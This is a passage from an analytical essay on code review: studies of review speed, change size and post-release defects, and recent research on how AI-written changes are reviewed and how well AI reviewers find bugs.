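Gerrit gives every review an identifier, which also appears in the message attached to the merged code. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) used these identifiers to match reviews to code in three open-source projects: Qt, an application framework; VTK, a 3D graphics toolkit; and ITK, an image analysis toolkit. They then searched the messages for defect numbers that appeared with words such as "bug" or "fix". If a fix came within six months after a release, they counted a post-release defect in the component (a directory of files) that the fix changed.

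Attempts to match changes to their reviews often fail. McIntosh and colleagues also tried Android and LibreOffice, but dropped both projects because they could link only 2 per cent of Android's changes and 14 per cent of LibreOffice's to reviews.

Counting defects by directory doesn't identify the change that introduced each one. Other researchers use an algorithm called SZZ, which takes the lines that a fix altered, finds the change that last touched them, and labels that change as the source of the bug. It can pick the wrong change, for example if the last edit to a line only changed its indentation. If the fix only adds missing code, there may be no earlier line to trace.

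Both methods count only defects that someone noticed and fixed. A popular component will therefore seem worse than an obscure one of the same quality.

### Elapsed time is mostly waiting

Researchers usually estimate review speed by dividing the lines in a change by the hours between its submission and approval. Most of those hours are not spent reading. Rigby and Bird (2013) found median times to approval of 17.5 hours at the chip maker AMD, 15.7 in Google's Chromium OS project, and between 14.7 and 19.8 in three Microsoft projects. The median change at AMD had 44 lines. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would finish it in about 13 minutes, just over 1 per cent of AMD's median approval time.

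McIntosh and colleagues use a cautious version of the measure. They call a review hasty if the reviewer approved the change faster than 200 lines per hour of elapsed time. They consider these reviews certainly rushed, because nobody can spend longer reading a change than it has been open. But a review does not count as hasty if the reviewer leaves the change for a day and then approves it after a glance.

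| Lines in the change | Hasty if approved in less than |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 minutes |
| 44 | 13 minutes |
| 400 | 2 hours |
| 3,500 | 17.5 hours |

The measure also depends heavily on size. A 500-line change that waits two hours for approval counts as hasty and a 300-line change that waits just as long does not, even if the reviewers read both at the same speed. A link between hasty reviews and later defects could therefore be due to the size of the changes.

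### Reviews of files that proved defective

*Investigating Code Review Practices in Defective Files* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2015) examined 11,736 reviews of changes to 24,486 files in Qt. Files that later had defects had received less rigorous reviews than clean files. For example, reviewers had covered more lines per hour.

The same was true of files that had already had defects, although reviewers had good reason to be careful with them. Reviews of these files had shorter discussions and more revisions that nobody commented on. The first response tended to come later, yet the review rate in lines per hour was still higher, possibly because the changes were larger.

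Most of the elapsed time is spent waiting, so change size alone can produce this result. If reviewers approve a 50-line change and a 500-line change after 20 hours each, the review rates are 2.5 and 25 lines per hour. Files that developers rewrite in large pieces will therefore seem to get faster reviews, and they will probably also have more defects because more of their code is new. The Qt results are consistent with hurried reading letting defects through, but also with reading speed making no difference.

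### Coverage and participation

McIntosh and colleagues asked whether components had fewer post-release defects when reviewers had looked at a larger share of their changes, a measure they call coverage. The table, calculated from their counts, compares components in which every change was reviewed with all the others.

| Release | Components with defects, every change reviewed | Components with defects, all others |
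|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

Only the difference in Qt 5.1.0 is statistically significant evidence that review coverage helps. The difference in ITK is in the opposite direction, but only 8 of its 352 changes lacked a review, so many of the 93 other components may not have changed during the period.

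These comparisons ignore other differences between components. McIntosh and colleagues fitted regressions that could also account for size, complexity, earlier defects, the amount of recent change and the number of authors. Coverage was then significant in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK but not in Qt 5.1.0 or ITK, which reversed the earlier results for the two Qt releases. Part of the effect in Qt 5.0.0 may come from one subsystem, QtSerialPort. Its developers had written much of it before Qt adopted Gerrit, in a part of the project with lax review rules. Code from such an area may also be less mature in other ways.

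McIntosh and colleagues also examined participation in reviews, using only fully reviewed components. VTK had too few of these to be included. A larger share of changes approved without discussion was associated with more defects in both Qt releases and in ITK. The share of changes approved only by the people who wrote them was linked to defects only in Qt 5.0.0, and the share of hasty reviews only in Qt 5.1.0. Counting reviews as hasty above 100 lines per hour instead of 200 made little difference.

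McIntosh and colleagues' best-known result is that poor review participation is associated with up to five additional post-release defects. They predicted this increase for a Qt 5.0.0 component in which authors alone approved at least 84 per cent of the changes. For review speed, they predicted that a typical Qt 5.1.0 component would have a defect once a tenth of its reviews were hasty. But they rounded every positive prediction up to a whole number, so 0.05 defects became one. A tenth is therefore only the point at which the prediction rises above zero, and a defect may still be unlikely there.

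Review speed was also one of the weaker predictors. McIntosh and colleagues judged each variable by how much the model's AIC, a score of fit that penalises extra variables, worsened without it. In Qt 5.1.0, AIC worsened by 8 points without hasty reviews, 28 without earlier defects, and 85 without the number of people who had each made less than 5 per cent of a component's changes.

### The 2020 replication

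McIntosh and colleagues published an extended analysis in 2016 that allowed for curved relationships and included more review measures, such as the typical length of discussion. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues repeated it with the same Qt data in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), then applied the method to five releases of Google's Chrome browser.

The review measures added almost nothing to the models' fit. For the two Qt releases, the models explained 62 and 66 per cent of the variation in defects with the review measures, and 61 and 64 per cent without them. The fit hardly changed for Chrome either.

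The results for individual measures also varied between releases and projects. Hasty reviews were among the strongest predictors in Qt 5.1, but the original study had dropped that measure from its analysis of Qt 5.0 because it was too closely correlated with other variables. Discussion length mattered in both Qt releases but not in Chrome. Krutauz and colleagues attribute much of this variation to how analysts choose between correlated variables, a judgement that can change the result. They discussed their findings with McIntosh, who thought review measures were unlikely to explain more than traditional predictors such as size and earlier defects.

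Krutauz and colleagues then used Bayesian networks, which map how variables depend on one another instead of treating them all as possible causes of one outcome. They found no direct link between the review measures and post-release defects. Changes without discussion tended to occur in files with many earlier defects, and those files had more defects after release.

Careful review may still help. Poor reviews may have caused some of the earlier defects, in which case a model that attributes later defects to earlier ones would understate the effect of reviewing. A measure of speed that consists mostly of waiting time would also predict defects poorly, even if reading speed mattered a great deal. The replication casts more doubt on the original effect sizes, so a manager has no good reason to expect five fewer defects, or any particular number, from stopping hasty approvals.

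### Comments on large changes

Some researchers judge reviews by their comments, which are available immediately and are tied to a particular change. Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) interviewed developers at Microsoft about which comments they found useful. They then trained a model to recognise such comments and applied it to 1.5 million comments from five projects. The proportion of useful comments fell as the number of files in a change rose.

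Reviewers may have paid less attention to each file in the larger changes. They may also have needed to ask more questions to understand those changes. Developers at Microsoft tended not to count requests for clarification about their code as useful, since these do not improve the code. However, the answers may help a reviewer find a defect. The result concerns the mix of comments, so it does not show how many problems reviewers missed.

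Dos Santos and Nunes (2017) studied a commercial project whose developers worked at several sites. Larger changes took longer to review, attracted fewer reviewers and received fewer comments per line. They concluded that change size negatively affected every outcome they used to gauge review effectiveness.

In 2017, Thongtanunam and colleagues found that larger changes were more likely to attract discussion, which can be true even if comments per line fall as changes grow. If a 50-line change gets two comments and a 500-line change gets five, the larger change has more discussion but only a quarter as many comments per line. As with the Cisco chart, the fall in comments per line may mean that reviewers paid less attention or that there was less to comment on.

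Comments are also a poor guide to defects because most of them are about something else. According to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, Czerwonka and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015) that only about 15 per cent of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, and even fewer to one serious enough to block the change. Open-source reviews average two or three comments. If the same 15 per cent applied there, reviewers would mention one possible defect in every two or three reviews.

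Beller and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the changes developers made to open-source code during review made it easier to maintain, while a quarter affected what the program did. Thongtanunam and colleagues also found that reviewers in Qt mostly dealt with maintainability, in both defective and clean files. Reviewers who comment less on large changes could therefore mainly be making fewer remarks about naming and documentation. The number of comments could also hold steady while reviewers missed more logic errors.

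The 15 per cent figure is a reason to doubt that review alone will catch serious errors, but it doesn't measure effectiveness either, because it doesn't show what share of those errors review misses.

### Why large changes leave more defects behind

Kononenko and colleagues (2015) used SZZ to look for missed defects at Mozilla and found that 54 per cent of changes that passed review introduced a bug. Larger changes were more likely to do so. Reviewers' experience and workload, and the number of people involved, were also associated with missed bugs.

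The link with size would appear even if reviewers read large changes just as well as small ones. Suppose all code has 10 defects per thousand lines before review, and reviewers always find half of them. Five per thousand lines remain. If these are scattered at random, the chance that a change of *n* lines still has at least one is

1 − e^(−0.005 × *n*)

| Lines in the change | Share of defects found in review | Chance that at least one remains |
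|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 22% |
| 200 | 50% | 63% |
| 500 | 50% | 92% |

The 500-line change is four times as likely as the 50-line change to introduce a bug, even though both reviews were equally effective. If it were split into ten 50-line changes, each would be less likely to introduce a bug, but the ten together would still contain an average of 2.5 missed defects.

Software engineers use the link between change size and defects to predict which changes are risky. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* covers six open-source and five commercial projects. Its models estimate a change's risk from factors such as the number of lines added and the developer's experience, without information about how the change was reviewed.

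Counting the remaining defects per line would remove the simplest part of this problem, but large changes would still be different kinds of changes from small ones. Thongtanunam found in *Review Dynamics and Their Impact* that reviewers' agreement with earlier votes on a change was associated with how defect-prone the change was, but that the change's characteristics and the overall amount of review activity had stronger associations.

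As in the industrial inspection records, reviewers may slow down for changes that look risky, which could hide a real effect of speed. The Qt records show little sign that reviewers took more care with files that had past defects, but reviewers may recognise risk in other ways.

A better study would compare the defects found in review of each change with those traced to the same change later. Researchers could then estimate the effectiveness of fast and slow reviews of similar changes. They would also need to measure reading time, perhaps from activity in the review tool, and separate real defects from requests for better names. None of the studies of Qt, Chrome, Microsoft or Mozilla described here did all of this.

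### Typical changes and what developers accept

Small changes are common across very different organisations. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* examined the review policies of 25 projects and the archives of six. Rigby and Bird later compared open-source projects with Google-led projects, teams at Microsoft and AMD, and older records of formal inspections at Lucent. The median review covered 44 lines at AMD and 263 at Lucent, with the Microsoft projects in between. Most reviews involved about two reviewers and ended within a day.

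Rigby and Bird think the organisations' similar review habits reflect general principles of good practice, because the organisations arrived at them independently. However, the organisations also use similar tools and copy one another's advice. Their agreement is reasonable evidence that small changes and quick responses are practical, but weaker evidence that they are the best way to find defects. Companies notice delays immediately but may never learn which review missed a bug. Teams that adjust their habits mainly to avoid delays will settle on changes that are easy to approve quickly.

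Developers say they would accept much larger reviews than these. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, by Kudrjavets and Rastogi, surveyed 75 developers in 2022, most with over ten years' experience. The median for the largest acceptable review was 800 lines, and answers from industry and open-source developers did not differ significantly. At 200 lines an hour, 800 lines would take four hours to read, twice Fagan's limit for a session.

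This is consistent with the small medians that Rigby and Bird found, because the largest review someone will accept should be well above the typical size. It does conflict with limits such as SmartBear's maximum of 400 lines. The survey can't show which limit is right, since it recorded what size developers said they would accept and did not test how well they reviewed changes that large. Kudrjavets and Rastogi also recruited respondents through social media and project contacts, and the answers about size were very uneven. They quote a developer from another survey who set the limit at 50 lines, beyond which "my brain doesn't have the capacity to do a good code review".

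Most respondents wanted faster reviews, but 91 per cent of the open-source developers and 69 per cent of those in industry were unwilling to compromise on code quality for speed. Developers may act differently under pressure. Kudrjavets and Rastogi cite a study of Mozilla in which developers sometimes found it acceptable to review less thoroughly to finish sooner.

However, a team can speed up reviews without making reviewers read faster. Of the respondents who ranked the delays, 49 per cent said the most important one to reduce was the whole period from submitting a change to merging it. At the AMD medians, a team could halve that period from 17.5 hours to under nine and still give the reviewer the same 13 minutes to read the code.

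## How AI-written changes are reviewed in practice

When Rigby and Bird found their small medians in 2013, people still wrote nearly all code by hand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI now writes 75 per cent or more of their new code. Some of it comes from coding agents, which edit files and submit pull requests themselves.

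### More changes, and larger ones

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on a mid-sized business-software company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 changes. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer merged. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90 per cent of its changes as AI-written. It had 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

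| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues conclude that the load per reviewer doubled, but they divided all changes by all reviewers, including changes that no human reviewed. After allowing for the smaller share of changes that humans reviewed, the number of human-reviewed changes per reviewer rose by roughly 60 per cent, and the number with a written comment by only about 10 per cent. Individual reviewers' records fit this, with the median reviewer commenting on about three changes a month throughout while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The number of changes with no human review rose about ninefold.

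Developers mostly did not cut their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since changes of ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 per cent of the total. Smaller pieces would have made each review easier. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard the rise in output as an upper bound for the industry.

Open-source AI projects show a similar rise. Bodkin and colleagues found that the median regular contributor across 2,135 repositories submitted 6,260 lines in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,720 in the second quarter of 2026. These totals include generated files and count each edited line twice, as a deletion and an addition.

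*Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that code volume at Salesforce rose by about 30 per cent and that changes "regularly" exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. "Regularly" could mean one change in three or one in fifty, so this is weak evidence about the typical review.

### Changes with no recorded review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews of 33,596 changes that coding agents submitted on GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61 per cent of the changes. AI agents alone reviewed 23 per cent, and people visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16 per cent.

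Those figures seem to show that people rarely check agents' code, but the comparison with human-written changes in the same repositories does not support this:

| | Agent-written, all repositories | Agent-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by agents | 23% | 41% | 35% |
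| Some human participation | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In repositories with both kinds of change, people took part in reviewing each about equally often. In the other repositories, about 74 per cent of the agent-written changes had no recorded review. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on which projects are in the sample. All of them are public, so the sample cannot represent private company code. They also all have at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, which indicate popularity, but a popular project may still have a single maintainer with no colleague to review changes.

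People may also read code without leaving a record. A developer may check an agent's work before submitting it, or a maintainer may read a change and merge it without comment. Duma and colleagues counted every change without review comments as unreviewed, because they could not identify silent approvals. At the company He and colleagues studied, the same rule would have given a human review rate of about 21 per cent instead of 68.

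A human comment may also be weak evidence that anyone reviewed the change carefully. Duma and colleagues count remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review. In the shared repositories, 26 per cent of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2 per cent on human-written changes. A person can tell an agent to fix a failing test whether or not they have read the change.

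The 61 per cent may be out of date too. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed public repositories over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14 per cent, about the same as for human-written changes. Projects seem to have begun treating agents' work like other code.

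This result depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40 per cent of agent-written changes, the developer who started the agent was the only person who examined the code. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

Bodkin and colleagues' data are more recent and define review more strictly, as a formal review by a person other than the account that submitted the change. In June 2026, 71 per cent of merged changes with traces of AI had such a review, compared with 79 per cent of changes without them. The gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of contributors. For accounts with 300 or more merged changes in a quarter, only 20 per cent of changes had such a review. Several AI tools leave no trace, so many of the changes without traces are probably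 AI-written too, which makes the comparison less clear.

### Fewer comments per line

Bodkin and colleagues also counted the comments that human reviewers attached to particular lines. Comments per KLOC fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026, which they consider suggestive of reduced attention. Their monthly totals also give the average size of a reviewed change and the number of comments it received:

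| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per KLOC | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Mean lines per change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per change fell by only about a quarter. If changes without traces of AI had stayed at 366 lines, that fall would have lowered comment density to 3.0 per KLOC instead of 1.82, so larger changes account for more than half of the drop.

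As with the Cisco chart, the density may be lower because reviewers were less attentive or because there was less to comment on, for example if the extra lines are generated files or routine tests. The density fell almost as much in 332 repositories that were active throughout, so new projects joining the sample do not fully explain the drop.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, removed some of these differences by comparing each reviewer's earlier reviews with their later ones. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes in 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent of reviews. Comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review between the first and last tenths of the reviewers' experience. The median size of the changes stayed about the same, so size does not explain either trend.

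Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had become used to approving agents' code and were inspecting it less. One reason they give is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find fewer problems approve more and comment less. All the main agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality. Approvals of human-written changes in the same repositories did not rise, which rules out general leniency but fits improving agents as well as it fits less careful inspection of their code.

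A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that approvals still rose with experience after adjusting for the size of each change. It also found that these comments contain little to analyse, since the median comment had 11 words and about a quarter had five or fewer.

Other studies disagree about whether AI-written changes attract more discussion. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agent-written changes, in total and per changed line. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes from four of the five agents studied received more comments on average than human-written ones. A study by He and colleagues also found about 9 per cent more comments from humans on AI-written changes, after adjusting for author, month and size. Extra comments could reflect closer reading, worse code or back-and-forth with the agent.

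### What reviewers say

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers at a large multinational software company how their work had changed. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review load, then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. The survey ran in July and August 2026 and drew 2,590 usable responses.

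Of those asked, 56 per cent said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22 per cent said it had become easier. The table shows their answers about particular problems.

| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
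| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

These answers are the most direct evidence that reviewers think they are reading less thoroughly. They do not show how many more defects the reviewers missed. Only 9 per cent of the people invited gave usable answers, and those with strong views about reviewing may have been more likely to reply. The comparisons with earlier practice rely on respondents' memories, and each comes from only about 240 to 320 people.

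Other answers were less negative. Respondents were less likely than before to see descriptions that lacked needed context, and they reported no clear difference in how often changes lacked evidence of testing. Seventy-one per cent said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. A reviewer who leaves small errors to a tool could reasonably read faster than the old limits allow, provided the tool catches those errors.

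The interviews help explain the shallow reviews. Some developers described authors who had not read their own code and passed reviewers' comments straight to an agent. One said "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". The interviewees also complained of seeing the same mistakes repeatedly, but survey respondents said this happened less often than before. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with heavy review loads may see more of the worst cases.

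Using AI to review code did not seem to make the workload easier to manage. People who had used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had not, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it. Even so, 78 per cent of the users asked thought it had improved the quality of their reviews.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about responsibility for AI-written changes. Respondents' willingness to review such a change depended on whether it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project and evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. When these are missing, the reviewer has to work out what the code is for and whether it works, which Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability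 debt". The answers are self-reports and responses to hypothetical scenarios, so they describe what reviewers say they would do.

Both surveys suggest that reviewers care about more than the number of lines. Newman and colleagues asked respondents which measures helped most, apart from using AI to review. In their top two choices, 27 per cent included expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it, and 26 per cent included more context on the author's intent. Another option, blocking changes above a certain size or complexity, was chosen by 11 per cent, although fewer people had seen that tried.

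### Sizes and speeds against the limits

The typical change is still small. The median at the company He and colleagues studied nearly doubled to 61 lines, but that is far below SmartBear's maximum of 400 and would take about 18 minutes to review at 200 lines an hour. The averages in open-source AI projects are above 400 lines, but a few enormous changes could account for that. These averages and the survey answers suggest that reviewers see oversized changes more often than before, while most changes remain within the limits.

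None of these studies measured reading time, so they cannot show how fast anyone reads. Yu and colleagues found that the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. They infer that reviewers spent more time in the queue and less inspecting code, but the data support only the longer wait. Time to merge is no better a guide, and the findings on it differ. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that projects merged agents' changes faster on average than people's. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merge. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) also found slower merging for bots' changes that GitHub's AI reviewer had examined.

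By a rough calculation, developers have just about enough time to review code at 200 lines an hour if one person reads each change. The median regular contributor in Bodkin and colleagues' data submitted about 1,360 lines a week in the second quarter of 2026. If developers review as much code as they write, each needs nearly seven hours a week at that rate, up from about two and a half in early 2024. Newman and colleagues' median respondent reported reviewing for six to ten hours a week. With two readers per change, each developer would need nearly 14 hours. The two datasets cover different people, so the comparison is only approximate. The most prolific contributors also submit far more than the median, so some teams must have far too little time for even one careful reader per change.

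### Defects after merging

No study here shows that reviewers now find a smaller share of defects, because none counted the defects in the reviewed code. He and colleagues come closest, with two indirect measures. They found that the share of changes that undo an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly as human review decreased. They also checked whether authors had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it, and found that in the next 7 or 14 days authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

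This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as He and colleagues say, but a large fall in review effectiveness could still go unnoticed. Suppose human-written code had 20 defects per KLOC and reviewers found half, leaving 10. If AI-written code has 12 and reviewers find two, 10 still remain, although review effectiveness has fallen from 50 to 17 per cent. Revert counts also exclude any defect that a developer fixes in a later change.

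Less reassuringly, He and colleagues estimate that at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, the number of bug fixes per developer was 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been repairing new ones. The researchers had no bug-tracking data to tell which. They also sorted changes by title, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do.

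The fall in coverage matters even if reading speed and change size have no effect. If human reviewers find half the defects in every change they review, and defects are spread evenly, a drop in coverage from 89 to 68 per cent lowers the share they find across all the code from about 45 to 34 per cent. The loss would be smaller if the company skipped human review mainly for low-risk changes, which it may have done when it began approving some changes automatically. The loss also depends on how many of the missed defects the AI reviewers catch.

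## Whether change size also limits AI reviewers

An AI reviewer does not tire, so the advice to stop after an hour or two does not apply to it, but the limits on speed and size could still apply in another form. One that does little computation per line resembles a person reading fast. A large change also gives it a longer input, with more files to relate to one another, which may lower its accuracy however much computation it does.

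### Detection rates by change size

The best test so far uses bugs that people confirmed and fixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. In half the tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half, someone found it afterwards. An AI agent receives the change and the rest of the project, with no hint that there is a bug, and ranks its findings by severity. The main score is the share of tasks in which one of the agent's first five findings describes the known bug.

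The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 71.9 per cent of the bugs. Agents did worse on larger changes. With the model and other features of the task held constant, the odds of finding the bug fell by 41 per cent for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of change size. An agent that finds 60 per cent of the bugs in changes of average size would find about 47 per cent in changes one standard deviation larger. Changes that mixed several kinds of file, such as code, tests and configuration, were also harder. The size of the whole project made no significant difference.

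This is stronger evidence than the Cisco chart, because every task has a known bug, whatever its size. But the main score counts only an agent's first five findings, so an agent that ranks five other real bugs above the known one gets no credit. Larger changes probably contain more bugs, so if the regression uses the same cap, some of the fall may come from it.

The agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6 per cent of runs, reported something about that file in 80.2 per cent, and identified the bug in 56.2 per cent. They more often failed to work out what was wrong with code they had opened than failed to open it, whereas people in Fregnan's experiment spent less time on the last file. The agents' odds of identifying the bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the change itself as when finding it required other files, project knowledge or running the program.

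These harder bugs were more common in two large proprietary codebases, where agents' scores fell by up to 25.5 per cent. The difference in visibility explains only a fifth of the drop. The models may also have seen some of the open-source projects in training.

More computation helped OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna find more bugs. It found about 36 per cent of them at its lowest effort setting and 57 per cent at its highest, which cost 23 times as much. Yang and colleagues set the effort themselves and used the same tasks each time, whereas the people in the studies of reading speed chose their own pace. The results are therefore direct evidence that AI reviewers find more bugs when they read more thoroughly.

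Three other sources give figures for small and large changes: *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), the benchmark *SWR-Bench* (2025), and Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which describes a commercial review tool. The F1 score in the table combines the share of bugs found with the share of findings that are correct.

| Source and AI reviewer | Measure | Small or simple changes | Large or complex changes |
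|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | F1 | 0.657 (under 10 lines) | 0.043 (over 150 lines) |
| *SWR-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | share of issues found | 38% (one issue) | 9% (five or more issues) |
| Anthropic, Claude Code Review | findings per change | 0.5 (under 50 lines) | 7.5 (over 1,000 lines) |

The fifteenfold drop in F1 is weak evidence about the effect of change size. Kumar and colleagues planted textbook bugs in 100 short pieces of code, none over 40 lines, and added 50 real changes. All 48 changes over 50 lines were real, while all but two of the 102 shorter ones had planted bugs, so the models may have struggled with real bugs at any length. The study also reports that two models' combined findings covered a smaller share of the bugs than one model's alone. This should be impossible, which is a reason to be cautious about the other figures.

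*SWR-Bench* varies the number of issues in a change, not the number of lines. The tool found 0.38 issues on average when the change had one, and about 0.44 (9 per cent) when it had five. It seems to have found roughly the same number however many there were. Its effectiveness therefore fell, but this may be specific to tools that make one pass and write few comments.

InfoQ (2026) reported Anthropic's figures for its AI review tool, which cover changes at the company itself. The tool assigns more agents to larger changes. It found something in 84 per cent of changes over 1,000 lines and 31 per cent of those under 50. The average number of findings per change works out to more than 10 per KLOC in the small changes and fewer than 7.5 in the large ones, so density fell with size, as it did at Cisco. Neither trend measures the tool's effectiveness, because Anthropic does not report what the tool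 missed. Engineers marked less than 1 per cent of findings as incorrect, but they may not have checked all the others.

None of these studies tested an AI reviewer on the same code both whole and in pieces. The closest test, in CRBugBench, let GPT-5.6 Sol divide its review among several sub-agents, which cost more than three times as much. Detection rose by 6 percentage points for bugs that human reviewers had missed and fell by nearly 4 points for bugs they had caught.

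### Mistakes in small changes

Keeping changes small would not make AI reviewers reliable. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 agent-written patches to the web framework Django. All the patches passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Even the best setting, Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 45 per cent of the wrong patches. That figure may overstate the reviewer's failures, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original request may not require what the stricter test checks. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews, or 9 per cent.

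Those patches were probably short. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) report in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* that a fix in that benchmark is about 14 lines long. They also asked coding agents whether finished implementations were correct, and the agents were right 53 per cent of the time.

The scoring of CRBugBench explains how that can be consistent with a result of 71.9 per cent there. The benchmark gives credit for naming the bug among five findings and does not penalise false alarms. Opus 5 reported about six findings per change. An agent that reports six problems in every change could score well on CRBugBench and still be no help in deciding which changes to merge.

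An AI reviewer can miss a bug even in a single function if it lacks information about what the code should do. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early, in every run. When the bug broke an unstated business convention, detection ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), models from three families missed 57 of 110 defective short Python functions that had passed their visible tests. In 44 of those 57, the written requirements did not settle what the code should do, though this finding is only suggestive because two AI models made that judgement afterwards. A human reviewer may know the convention, but making the change smaller would not give the AI that information.

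### The case for ending human inspection

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers for most changes, based on three premises: agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply; human review of AI-written code gives no real assurance and cannot keep up; and the costs of human review now exceed its benefits.

Monperrus bases the claim about agents' ability partly on SWE-bench, where agents went from resolving under 2 per cent of real software issues to over 70 per cent in about two years. But SWE-bench measures how well agents write fixes, not how well they judge them, and Shen and colleagues report that stricter tests reject 18.6 per cent of the passing patches. CRBugBench, published later, supports the claim better. On that benchmark, Opus 5 found 64.2 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had let through. Agents may also read code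 that nobody else would. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessing AI reviews of research papers noted that the AI reviewers had found faults in the papers' code that human referees would not have looked for.

Opus 5 also missed 20 per cent of the bugs that people had caught, and people were better than agents at noticing what makes code hard to maintain. The gap is much wider for the files that tell coding agents how to work. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that three AI reviewers each raised under 4 per cent of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. These files are prose, so the result may not apply to code.

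Review is also meant to spread knowledge, and Monperrus predicts that agents will do this by writing explanations. But in the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62 per cent said their exchanges with authors already felt less like mentoring.

Monperrus is right that human review has trouble keeping up, as company records from He and colleagues show, but the claim that it gives no assurance is too strong. Human reviewers caught about half the bugs that Yang and colleagues found in their search, a figure that excludes bugs nobody has found yet. Most of the evidence that people now approve AI-written code without reading it properly is indirect, and poor reading under pressure does not show that careful reading would fail.

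The claim about costs depends on how much a person adds after an agent has reviewed the change. In CRBugBench, Opus 5 alone found 71.9 per cent of the bugs, while Opus 5 and the original human reviewers together found 82.1 per cent, so people added about 10 percentage points. This figure depends on the even split between bugs caught before and after the merge, and it assumes that people would search just as well after seeing the agent's comments. Whether the gain is worth the reviewers' time depends on what a missed bug costs, as in McCann's model.

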